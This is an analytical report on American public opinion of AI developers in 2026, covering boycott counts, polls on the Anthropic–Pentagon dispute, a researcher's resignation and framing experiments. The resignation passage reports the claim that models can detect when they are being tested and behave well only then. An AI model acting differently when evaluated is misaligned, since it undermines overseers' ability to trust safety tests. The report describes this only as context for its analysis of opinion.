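The campaign's total soon grew much larger. *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, put it at 700,000, and a comment on the post gave 1.2 million, apparently by the day of the deal. *Cancel ChatGPT* (Farrant, 2026) reported 1.5 million as of 2 March, and the total later reached 2.5 million. If the forum's dates are right, nearly half of the final total came before most people could have heard about OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon.

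These totals include more than cancellations. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explained that the 2.5 million included people who had cancelled, people who had pledged to stop using ChatGPT, and people who had only shared news of the boycott. The technology site TechRounder quoted QuitGPT describing the number as an estimate from signatures, social media shares and app data. Someone who signed, shared a post and deleted the app could be counted three times unless the organisers removed duplicates.

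Even if all 2.5 million had been separate people who left for good, they would have been 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. Retellings tend to lose the distinction between such counts and the number of people who left. *Raving Against the Machine*, a later and sympathetic article, said that QuitGPT had persuaded over four million people to cancel their subscriptions.

### Which side the public took

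Polls are a better guide than app data to opinion of the dispute, because people can take a side without using either chatbot. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) surveyed 1,541 registered voters online from 8 to 12 March. It described the dispute and asked whom they agreed with. An Economist/YouGov poll that month asked more generally whether AI companies should be able to restrict how the military uses their tools, or whether the military should be able to use them any way it wants.

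| | Agreed with Anthropic | Agreed with Hegseth | Companies may restrict use | Military may use AI as it wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 47% | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Democrats | 78% | 4% | 64% | 10% |
| Republicans | 14% | 62% | 24% | 47% |

Democrats and Republicans took opposite sides in Change Research's poll, although the firm wrote that support for Anthropic held "across party lines". Anthropic led nationally because Democrats were more united than Republicans and because independents preferred it by 60% to 17%. Voters from military families were more evenly divided, at 44% to 35%.

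The wording probably helped Anthropic a little. Respondents were told that the company's rules were there to prevent misuse, and that Hegseth thought AI companies should support national defence without conditions. A pollster could have asked, just as accurately, whether a private company or an elected government should decide how the military fights. But YouGov got a similar result with a question that mentioned neither misuse nor Anthropic.

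Trump had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company" more than a week before either poll. Some Republicans may have followed his lead, while others may have always thought that a contractor shouldn't set terms for the military. One of Change Research's respondents compared Anthropic to a fork maker that forbids customers from using its forks with their right hands. Without a poll from before the dispute, it is impossible to tell these explanations apart.

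People could side with Anthropic without trusting it. In YouGov's poll, people who expected AI to harm society supported the companies' right to set limits by 52% to 18%, while those who expected it to benefit society were split, with 40% for the companies and 45% for the military. Much of Anthropic's support therefore came from people who were wary of its product and presumably welcomed any restriction on it.

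### Whether the effect lasted

Lee's app data stop on 3 March, so they can't show how many people returned to ChatGPT. The analytics company Pulsar scored how positively people discussed each company online, using data that stop on 4 March. Digiday reported that Anthropic's score rose from 61.2 to 63.9 out of 100 after the deal, while OpenAI's fell from 55.5 to 49.3.

Surveys from later in the year suggest that the dispute had little effect on the wider public. In Morning Consult's figures, net trust rose slightly for Anthropic and fell slightly for OpenAI in the year to April 2026. Both changes are consistent with an effect from the dispute, but they cover a whole year and are small enough to have other causes. In an August survey of young adults reported by The News International, Amodei scored worse than Altman on trust, probably because many respondents had never heard of him. The result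 also suggests that most young people hadn't come to admire him for his stand against the Pentagon.

The Axios Harris ranking, which put Anthropic 53 places above OpenAI, is harder to interpret because Harris collected its ratings in February and March. Some people rated the companies before the dispute and others in the middle of it, so the ranking may have captured a temporary reaction. If Harris published the scores by interview date, readers could see how much the ratings changed during the dispute.

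The ranking also found almost no difference between Democrats' and Republicans' opinions of Anthropic, which seems inconsistent with Change Research's results a few weeks later. Both polls may be right. Harris asked only people who already knew the company, and it asked some of them before Trump attacked it. A Republican can also respect a company while thinking it was wrong about the Pentagon.

### A resignation and a statement

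On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI and said the two companies were more concerned with beating each other than with acting responsibly (PBS, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026).

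Coxon's reasons were partly technical. He told Axios that models were becoming harder to monitor, and that it was now "just a daily fact" that they could detect when researchers were testing them (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). A model that detects a test may behave well only during the test, so good results are less reassuring. He also pointed to recent cybersecurity incidents at AI laboratories. Because he had given up his shares in Anthropic, his warning was harder to dismiss as self-interest, the usual complaint about executives who talk of extinction.

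His post passed 150 million views in two days, according to Forlini (2026), who complained that he hadn't told people what to do about the danger. Views count displays rather than people, and X has users worldwide, so far fewer Americans must have read it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, pointed out that others had said much the same before and attracted far less attention.

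The best-known reply from inside Anthropic mostly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger leads the company's alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* also quotes him as saying that "I believe Anthropic is trying its best". He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His frankness counts in Anthropic's favour for people judging its integrity, but what he admitted is alarming for people judging its ability to control what it builds.

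On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, organised a public statement against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It made three main accusations, which Constantin (2026), in *Not a safe AI company*, set out in more detail:

- Anthropic warns that AI systems able to improve themselves could escape human control, yet races to build them first and presents this work to investors as an advantage.
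- In February, it weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments, by dropping its promises to pause even if its rivals did not.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The signers disagree about almost everything else. They include Nate Soares, who heads a research institute that has long warned of extinction from AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed AI up. Mary Rasenberger runs the Authors Guild, which represents writers, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that there were over 1,000 signatures by 24 November. Each signer could have a different reason for signing, so the total doesn't show how many people believe any one of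 the accusations.

The policy change is the easiest of these to check, and Digiday had reported it in March. The accusation of racing is mostly about strategy, not facts. Anthropic openly builds advanced models, and has long argued that if someone is going to build them anyway, it is better for developers who take the danger seriously to be among the leaders. Its critics answer that another fast competitor makes everyone hurry, and that every company can use the same excuse. The lobbying charge is harder to settle because Anthropic has also campaigned for mandatory testing, and a proposal that protects the public in some respects can weaken a stricter bill in others.

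The introduction to the statement says Anthropic's rivals are racing too. It singles out Anthropic because no other developer relies so much on a reputation for safety. Someone who saw only the headline could easily conclude that Anthropic was more dangerous than OpenAI or xAI, which the statement does not claim.

### Polls before and after

General opinion of AI hardly changed after Coxon's post. In September, Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% of US adults thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). This was the highest figure since Reuters/Ipsos first asked the question in March. But if each poll had about 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on the change would be about four points, so the three-point rise could easily be chance.

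In the same September poll, 73% said AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% said slowing AI development would be good, while 13% said it would be bad. No evidence shows that Coxon created these majorities. The share who thought AI was advancing too fast was almost the same in Pew's February survey as in the AP-NORC poll that Scripps News reported a month after his post.

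All these questions are about AI or AI companies in general, so they might not detect a change in opinion of Anthropic alone. YouGov asked how trustworthy AI companies' leaders are on 13 November, five days before the statement. Repeating that question would give a better comparison, though it also groups the leaders together.

Opinion was also worsening before either dispute could have had much effect. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). A survey taken after any event in 2026 was therefore likely to find more pessimism than one taken in 2025.

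### Events, news and campaigns

The order of events in the Pentagon dispute suggests that the QuitGPT boycott campaign alone had not driven many people away from ChatGPT before the news of OpenAI's deal. QuitGPT claimed at least 700,000 supporters before the deal, yet ChatGPT's US downloads had grown by an average of 2% a day over the preceding month. Uninstalls jumped only on the day after OpenAI announced the deal.

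The boycott may still have made the reaction larger. After the deal, a Reddit post calling on people to cancel ChatGPT got 30,000 upvotes, and the campaign's Instagram account gained about 10,000 followers, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*. Other users posted instructions for deleting an account and moving to Claude, which gave angry customers a simple way to act immediately.

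The refusal probably attracted people to Claude, and the deal then seems to have put some off ChatGPT. Claude's downloads rose by 37% on 27 February, when Anthropic's refusal was the main news for most of the day. ChatGPT's downloads also rose that day, by 14%, and began to fall only the next day. But Gemini's downloads also grew faster than usual over the two days, so some of the growth may have come from greater interest in chatbots in general.

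The effect of news coverage is much harder to separate from that of social media. Newspapers reported what people posted, and people posted links to newspapers, all within hours. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to survey the same people before and after the dispute and ask where they had heard about it.

In the autumn the distinction almost disappears, because Coxon's post was itself the event. Without X, his resignation might have been a short item in the business pages. His warning gave readers no obvious way to act on it. In March, people who disliked OpenAI's decision could move to Claude in a few minutes, and the download figures reflected this. People persuaded by Coxon had reason to distrust both companies, and possibly every other developer in the race, so the lack of a boycott on the same scale doesn't show that his readers were unmoved.

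Another comparison comes from February, when Anthropic refused the Pentagon and, in the same week, dropped its pledge to pause training if it couldn't guarantee that more powerful models were safe. Both decisions are evidence of whether the company keeps its principles when doing so hurts it. The refusal involved a deadline, a furious president and a rival to blame, and it led to record downloads. The change to the pledge was a revision to a policy document, and Digiday remarked that the public was responding to "the fight it can see", not to the fine print. Nine months later, the Center for AI Safety made the dropped pledge a central charge against Anthropic, which raised more than $81 billion the next day in the largest share offering in history.

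## What studies find when people are shown different accounts of AI

People chose how closely to follow the disputes of 2026, so those who heard most about them may already have differed from everyone else. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to read different accounts of AI.

A text about AI can change people's answers through framing or through new information. Framing, in the strict sense, changes what readers pay attention to but not what they know. New information gives them a fact or argument they didn't have, such as how much electricity an AI system uses, and may be a good reason to change their minds. Many experiments described as framing studies mix the two, because their opposing texts contain different facts.

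The changes in opinion these studies find may fade within days. People answer partly from whatever comes to mind easily, including an article they have just read. Some may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Researchers can't distinguish these effects from a lasting change of opinion if they survey people only minutes after the article.

### What people read and watch

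Surveys of media use are weaker evidence of cause than experiments, but they cover what people read and watch in ordinary life. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked 1,936 US adults in March 2020 what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Nearly half mentioned robots, computers or technology in general. Another 13% gave answers that fitted a "Pandora's box" frame, in which a technology escapes control or does terrible damage, and 9% gave answers fitting a "social progress" frame, in which it solves problems and improves life. Science fiction came to mind for 11%.

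News coverage had the opposite balance. From March to October 2020, 55% of it used the social progress frame and 33% the Pandora's box frame. People who followed technology news closely were more likely to mention either frame. The researchers interviewed 1,205 of the respondents again about six months later. After allowing for earlier attitudes, education, party and other differences, those who followed technology news almost daily had become about 0.3 points more favourable to AI, on a five-point scale, than those who rarely followed it.

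*Social Media Use and Attitudes toward AI* (2024) surveyed 5,110 people twice and found that heavier social media users tended to see algorithms, facial recognition and driverless vehicles as fairer and less threatening, and so viewed them more positively. This finding doesn't fit the theory that social media turns people against AI, though opinions of driverless vehicles may have little to do with opinions of developers such as OpenAI.

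Neither study can establish cause and effect. Someone who loves gadgets may read technology news, spend hours online and grow fonder of AI without either habit causing the change. Interviewing people twice helps show whether the habit or the attitude came first, but it doesn't remove hidden differences between people, such as a love of gadgets.

Some studies of news coverage don't measure how audiences react. Angela Yi and two colleagues scored the emotional words in 7,840 articles from 2019 to 2021 and found a more negative tone towards AI in liberal outlets, such as the *New York Times*, than in conservative ones, such as the *Wall Street Journal*. Dolan (2023), in *Liberal media outlets display a higher aversion to artificial intelligence*, reported that worries about AI worsening social biases explained the difference, while worries about jobs and privacy did not.

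In Pew's 2024 survey, almost equal shares of Democrats and Republicans lacked confidence in AI companies, and the gap between them opened only afterwards. This is evidence against the idea that readers simply absorb the tone of their newspapers, because Democrats should then soon have become more distrustful than Republicans. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) also found that people's politics and media habits predicted their views of AI much less well than their views of climate science. Its lead author, Dror Walter, said on the Annenberg Public Policy Center's website that AI "has not been politicized in the U.S., at least not yet". The party gap of 2026 suggests this has begun to change.

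### Warnings about extinction

Some critics of AI developers argue that talk of extinction distracts the public from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this idea in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Depending on their group, participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so the groups' texts were similar in style.

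The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants generally thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

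Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all 69 were false, three or four would probably pass the usual 5% test by chance (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5), so the researchers adjusted their results for the number of tests. After the adjustment, the drop in the second experiment has a p-value of 0.051, just above the 0.05 threshold. The experiments are therefore good evidence against a large distraction effect but not against a small one. Critics also worry about distraction among politicians and journalists, who have limited time, and a survey of the public can't test that.

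### What a shift of 0.28 points means

An invented example shows what an average shift on a five-point scale could mean in percentage points. Suppose 100 people would give the answers in the middle column below if they read nothing, and reading the headlines moves 28 of them up one answer. The average then rises by 0.28, from 2.75 to 3.03. In the last column, seven people have moved up from each of answers 1 to 4.

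| How capable AI is of causing a catastrophe | Without the headlines | With the headlines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 20 | 13 |
| 2 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 (highest) | 10 | 17 |
| Share answering 4 or 5 | 30% | 37% |

The share giving a high answer (4 or 5) rises by seven percentage points. That change can't be worked out from the average alone, because it depends on where the people who moved started. If all 28 had started at 1 or 2, the share wouldn't have changed, but if 25 of them had moved from 3 to 4, it would have risen by at least 25 points.

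Effects measured on different scales also need converting before they can be compared. A shift of 0.42 on a scale from 1 to 10 is proportionally smaller than a shift of 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, because it covers only about 5% of the range rather than 7%.

### Longer arguments

Longer texts, like headlines, can change people's opinions of AI. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three published articles about AI's most serious dangers. Afterwards, these readers rated AI's effect on society less positively and had less faith in safety testing.

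Readers did not hold developers more responsible for harm. Hou and colleagues described situations in which AI had caused a problem and asked people to rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility. The rankings of developers were about three times as likely if reading had no effect as if it had one (a Bayes factor of about 3). This is modest evidence, but it suggests that people can become more afraid of AI without blaming its developers more.

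A live argument had a similar effect on estimates of danger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience before and after a March 2026 talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave the talk, and Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, put counterarguments to him. About 180 people attended, and the researchers could match both surveys for 89 of them. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 left it unchanged.

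The paper's summary instead gives the median, which rose from 50% to 70% and makes the effect look three times as large. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers treated each answer as the middle of its range. The smallest possible rise in the median was therefore 20 points, and a few people moving up one range could cause it.

The talk mainly affected newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. But the audience was hardly typical of the public, since 93% of the matched audience agreed even before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

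Neither the study of the talk nor the study of the 97 readers had a proper control group. Researchers compared people's answers before and after, so they can't separate the effect of the argument from other influences, such as a wish to agree with the speaker after an hour-long talk.

### Wording and content

The main part of Hou and colleagues' study comes closest to a pure test of framing. Another 718 people read seven or eight pages about either language models or the recommendation systems that websites use. Each topic had two versions with the same facts, one that described the technology in human terms and one that did not. For example, the first version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the second referred to the mechanisms behind them.

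The evidence favoured this change of wording having no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including the responsibility of developers, and was inconclusive on the other. Hou and colleagues concluded that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. One weakness is that they excluded people who failed a reading test. Among those given texts about language models, this removed 12.5% of the readers of the human-like version and 19% of the readers of the plain one, so the remaining groups may no longer have been quite alike.

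Pictures may strengthen the effect of a frame. A 2022 paper by Brewer and colleagues describes an earlier experiment in which support for AI was highest among people who saw pictures of friendly robots with a text about social progress, and lowest among those who saw pictures of menacing machines from films with a text about disaster.

Even a short definition of AI can improve people's understanding of it. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), by the FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies communication about social issues, describes a pilot survey in which 250 people read one of five definitions of AI as a way of finding patterns in data. Their understanding improved on average, and 21% said theirs had changed. This is closer to persuasion by information than to framing, because some participants had at first described AI as a sentient being.

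The institute then tested messages about bias in AI on 7,867 adults, who had to keep a message on screen for at least 30 seconds and answered questions immediately afterwards. It advises campaigners to avoid stories centred on corporate interests and inevitable harm. It ran these experiments between July 2022 and March 2023, before or soon after ChatGPT's release, so the same messages might work differently on people who have now used a chatbot for years.

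### Jobs, electricity and art

The largest of these experiments concerned jobs and the economy. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). Some read a three-paragraph statement about AI and automation from an invented politician, who promised higher productivity and new jobs in the optimistic version, warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions in the pessimistic one, and did both in the balanced one. In the control group, which read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The table shows how far the readers' answers differed from the control group's, in percentage points.

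| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses when explaining their view |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

Outside experiments, people usually hear both optimistic and pessimistic arguments about AI. The balanced statement's effect on demand for intervention is almost exactly the sum of the other two statements' effects (6.7 − 2.6 = 4.1). Each figure has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so this may be a coincidence, but we would expect it if opposing arguments partly cancel out and the pessimistic one is stronger.

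All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for constraints on large technology companies, such as stricter rules or breaking them up. These increases were borderline statistically significant. Perhaps any reminder of AI's economic effects makes people think about controlling the companies that sell it.

Battiston and colleagues also offered participants real petitions on Change.org. In the control group, 45% were willing to sign one, and reading an optimistic or balanced statement lowered this by about three percentage points. Across the whole sample, almost 43% said they would sign, but only about 3% did, even though signing took only a few clicks.

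*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested how messages about AI and energy affected the views of 2,142 Americans. Some participants read that AI saves energy and helps to monitor the environment, and others read that it uses vast amounts of electricity. On a scale from −100 to 100, the favourable message raised ratings of AI's effect on the environment by 20.5 points, and the unfavourable one lowered them by 29.4. It made almost no difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist.

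Opinions of policy changed much less. The unfavourable message raised support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies by 5.4 points, from a control-group average of about 42. That is less than 3% of the width of the scale, compared with 15% for the rating of AI's effect on the environment. Brodeur and colleagues had predicted the direction of the change and used a one-sided test, which counts only changes in that direction. The p-value was 0.027. The more common two-sided test doubles this to 0.054, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 11 points.

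The unfavourable message also lowered people's ratings of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points, while the favourable one did not clearly change them. This fits Slovic's claim that bad news outweighs good. But the favourable message was mainly about energy-efficient buildings, while the unfavourable one was about AI more generally, and that alone could explain the difference.

These messages probably worked partly by informing people. Participants in every message group rated their own knowledge of AI and the environment lower than the control group rated theirs, perhaps because they realised how much they hadn't known.

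In *Artists or art thieves?*, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether tweets about AI image generators changed the opinions of 1,035 Americans. Some participants saw tweets that presented the generated images as real art, described artists' concerns, expressed artists' outrage or gave competing views. Some of these messages changed how people judged the generators. If the four groups were equal in size, each had at most 259 people, so a difference of less than about nine percentage points between two groups could be due to chance. The survey also found that people who followed technology news were more supportive of AI art but also more likely to believe that the generators would take artists' jobs and steal their styles. Media use may therefore increase both enthusiasm and worry.

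The effect of a message can depend on who reads it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) cites an experiment by Heinrich and Witko in which a message about AI replacing workers raised support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. In the Harvard study, people new to the argument about extinction changed their views most. These findings don't necessarily conflict. Knowing about technology may help people see what a law could do about job losses, while people who already know the extinction argument may learn little from hearing it again.

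### China, party and company names

Campaigns for the AI industry often describe AI development as a race with China. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports an experiment on this theme, conducted several years before ChatGPT. All participants read that the two countries were beginning an AI arms race. Some then read that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, and others read that the race could lead to a catastrophic war.

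The call to stay ahead did little to change what people wanted. One of the two warnings about war, which quoted Elon Musk, reduced agreement that the US should invest more in military AI. The report gives the reduction as 27% without stating a unit, so its size is unclear. A similar warning that quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking and appealed to common humanity had no clear effect, so the result may depend on the speaker or the exact wording. Because even the control group had read about an arms race, the experiment can't show how people would have answered without reading about one.

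Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* gives more recent figures, but they come from a poll rather than an experiment. In April 2026, most American voters preferred stricter rules for AI even if the US might lose its lead to China. Respondents had to choose between stricter rules and keeping the lead, though some may have wanted both. We can't tell whether mentioning China changed anyone's answer, because no second group was asked the question without it.

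A warning about partisan bias had a clearer effect in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), which studied 2,144 people's conversations with ChatGPT about their misconceptions. Telling people that the chatbot was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive, so a conversation that would otherwise have moved someone's opinion by ten points would move it by about seven.

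This experiment named a real product, but it measured how far people accepted ChatGPT's arguments, not whether they trusted OpenAI. Paid posts on X made a similar accusation by calling Anthropic and OpenAI "woke". Such posts might make Republicans less willing to believe a chatbot even if their opinion of its developer stays the same.

### Trust, real feeds and time

None of these experiments measured trust in AI developers as its main outcome. The closest measures are Hou and colleagues' question about responsibility and the questions about rules for companies. Support for rules is a poor measure of distrust, since *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulating AI. None of the experiments varied a developer's safety promises or attributed the same promise to different companies, so they can't show whether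 a company gains trust by publishing a safety policy or loses it by weakening one.

People also saw the messages in artificial conditions. *Expertise and emotion* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) came fairly close to a social media feed by showing 102 students in China invented Weibo posts. Students thought AI more useful after reading negative posts from apparent experts than after reading those from other popular accounts. Because every post was negative, the study can't show whether reading them made AI seem more or less useful than reading nothing.

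People also read more carefully in an experiment than they do online. Hou and colleagues tested their participants' comprehension, and FrameWorks Institute kept each message on screen for half a minute. Someone on X may scroll past the same message in a second, or read it with many mocking replies underneath. The experiments that reordered real feeds on X avoided this problem, but they measured feelings about political parties, not views of AI.

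We know even less about how long the changes last. The main results of these experiments come from the same sitting in which people read or heard the message. Two of the media-use studies questioned people twice, but the researchers did not control what people read in between. A shift of 0.28 points might disappear by the following week, or it might grow if people kept encountering the same argument. Hou and colleagues raise the possibility of growth even for the human-like wording that had almost no immediate effect.

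## How public distrust affects AI policy

Even a lasting change in public opinion of AI companies would affect policy only if it changed what people wanted from governments and what governments did. In the usual account, people who distrust the companies want them regulated, care enough about the subject to vote on it, and elect politicians who pass laws. Surveys cover the first step fairly well, but evidence on the later steps comes mostly from the US midterm elections of November 2026.

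### Distrust of companies and support for rules

In 2023, Americans who trusted AI companies less were more willing to restrict AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* used the AIMS survey of 1,099 US adults, recruited from online panels to match the census. It measured two outcomes, each the average of three answers on a scale from 1 to 7:

- *Support for slowing AI* combined support for public campaigns to slow AI development, support for government regulation that slows it, and disagreement with a statement opposing such regulation.
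- *Support for bans* combined support for banning AI that is smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and the development of sentient AI.

The averages were 4.8 and 4.7, a little above the midpoint. The table shows the change in support, in standard deviations, with each one-standard-deviation increase in the belief on the left. All the figures allow for differences such as age, education and politics.

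| Belief | Slowing AI | Slowing AI, allowing for perceived risk | Bans | Bans, allowing for perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | No clear effect |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.16 | +0.20 | +0.12 |
| Perceived risk of AI | – | +0.49 | – | +0.59 |

Trust in companies lowers support for slowing AI, but the effect is small. It is −0.14 standard deviations, or about a fifth of a point on the seven-point scale (one standard deviation is 1.56 points). The effect of perceived risk is more than three times as large.

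Whether −0.27 or −0.14 is the better estimate depends on why people see AI as risky. If distrust of the companies makes AI seem dangerous, controlling for perceived risk hides part of the effect of distrust, so −0.27 is better. If people distrust the companies because they already think AI is dangerous, −0.14 is better. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 on how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 7, that "AI requires regulation". Trust in technology firms had no significant effect on their answers. Political ideology and trust in government made no clear difference either. People who saw AI as riskier or knew more about it agreed more strongly.

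Much of the disagreement is probably because the studies measured different outcomes. Someone who admires OpenAI can easily agree that AI needs regulation, since the company has said so, but has less reason to want a ban on what the company is trying to build. The later study also covered more countries, asked about technology companies in general, and controlled for perceived risk, which weakened the effect of trust in the American survey too.

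In an experiment in the seven-country study, people chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. They chose proposals to protect people's safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals to promote innovation. Whether governments or technology firms would write the rules mattered only about a quarter as much. Who wrote the rules would probably have mattered more if distrust of firms were the main reason people wanted them. Even the less popular kinds of proposal got average ratings above the midpoint, so people seem to want regulation without having firm views on its design.

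### Two American surveys in 2026

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a probability sample of about 1,300 US adults the same questions in February–March and June–July 2026. Most of them, 1,241 people, answered both times. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives these results:

| | February–March | June–July |
|---|---|---|
| **Government has done too little to regulate AI** | 65% | 68% |
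| Democrats | 77% | 80% |
| Republicans | 53% | 58% |
| **Oppose new data centres in their area** | 49% | 61% |
| Democrats | 57% | 69% |
| Republicans | 39% | 54% |
| **Expect AI's effect on the US to be negative** | 42% | 39% |
| Democrats | 45% | 41% |
| Republicans | 38% | 36% |

In both surveys, only 8% said the government had done too much. People can also like AI and want more regulation, since 63% of people who used it many times a month or more thought the government had done too little.

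The rise in opposition to data centres is the only one of the three national changes that is too large to be explained by chance (95% confidence interval: about 7 to 17 points). Over the same four months, people became no more pessimistic about AI's effect on the country, so a general turn against AI can't easily explain the rise.

Many people may not have had an opinion of data centres until 2026. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reported in December 2025 that 36% of registered voters would support a data centre in their community, 32% would oppose it and 32% were unsure. Most had heard little or nothing about new ones being built. Their greatest concern was that data centres would use too much energy and raise local bills. That poll used an opt-in panel and different wording, so the exact size of the change since then is uncertain.

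### Wanting rules from a government people doubt

In February 2026, 67% of Americans told Pew that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. At about the same time, 65% told Annenberg that the government had regulated AI too little. These shares add up to 132%, so roughly a third of adults or more must hold both views. People can want more regulation while doubting that the government will do it well.

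Party loyalty explains part of the doubt about AI regulation. Pew Research Center found that Democrats overtook Republicans as the more doubtful party between 2024 and 2026. Democrats were also much more likely than Republicans to want more regulation, so many of them probably doubted the Trump administration rather than regulation itself.

In the AIMS results, trust in government raised support for slowing AI only when researchers compared people with equal trust in companies and AI systems. People who trust governments also tend to trust AI companies, and without that adjustment, trust in government was almost unrelated to support for slowing AI. Two of the three questions used to measure trust in government asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, not whether they deserve trust. The result may therefore not imply that Democrats' support would fall, although it seems to.

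Doubt about the government might affect which rules people want. A voter who thinks officials are incompetent or too close to the industry may prefer a flat ban to an agency that judges each model. None of these surveys tests this idea.

In the Annenberg survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI and 15% wanted the states to, while 33% were not sure. This gives some support to companies that want one national standard. But respondents weren't asked whether Congress should block state laws before it has passed strong rules of its own.

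### Whether AI mattered to voters

A view held by a large majority can have little influence on an election if the issue has low salience, meaning that voters care more about other issues. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reported that about four in ten midterm voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That leaves roughly three in ten for all other issues, including immigration, health care and AI. The poll covered about 80,000 voters, so sampling error is not a serious problem. But voters who blamed a data centre for a high electricity bill, or AI for a lost job, may have answered "the economy".

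Voters concerned about AI also had no obvious reason to prefer one party over the other. In December 2025, Russell and colleagues found that 23% trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 25% trusted Republicans more, and most trusted neither party or didn't know.

Candidates still treated the subject as important. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran adverts against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis that Semafor reported. *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes victory speeches, including Sherrod Brown's line in Ohio, "I do not work for data centers".

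Analysts disagree about whether AI changed the result of the 2026 midterms. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to its clients, described AI as a "newly prominent issue" and noted that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Hashim's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. These accounts are compatible, because candidates can campaign heavily on an issue that changes few votes. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* went further, claiming that voters' anxiety about AI and technology was at least partly responsible for the Democrats' victories.

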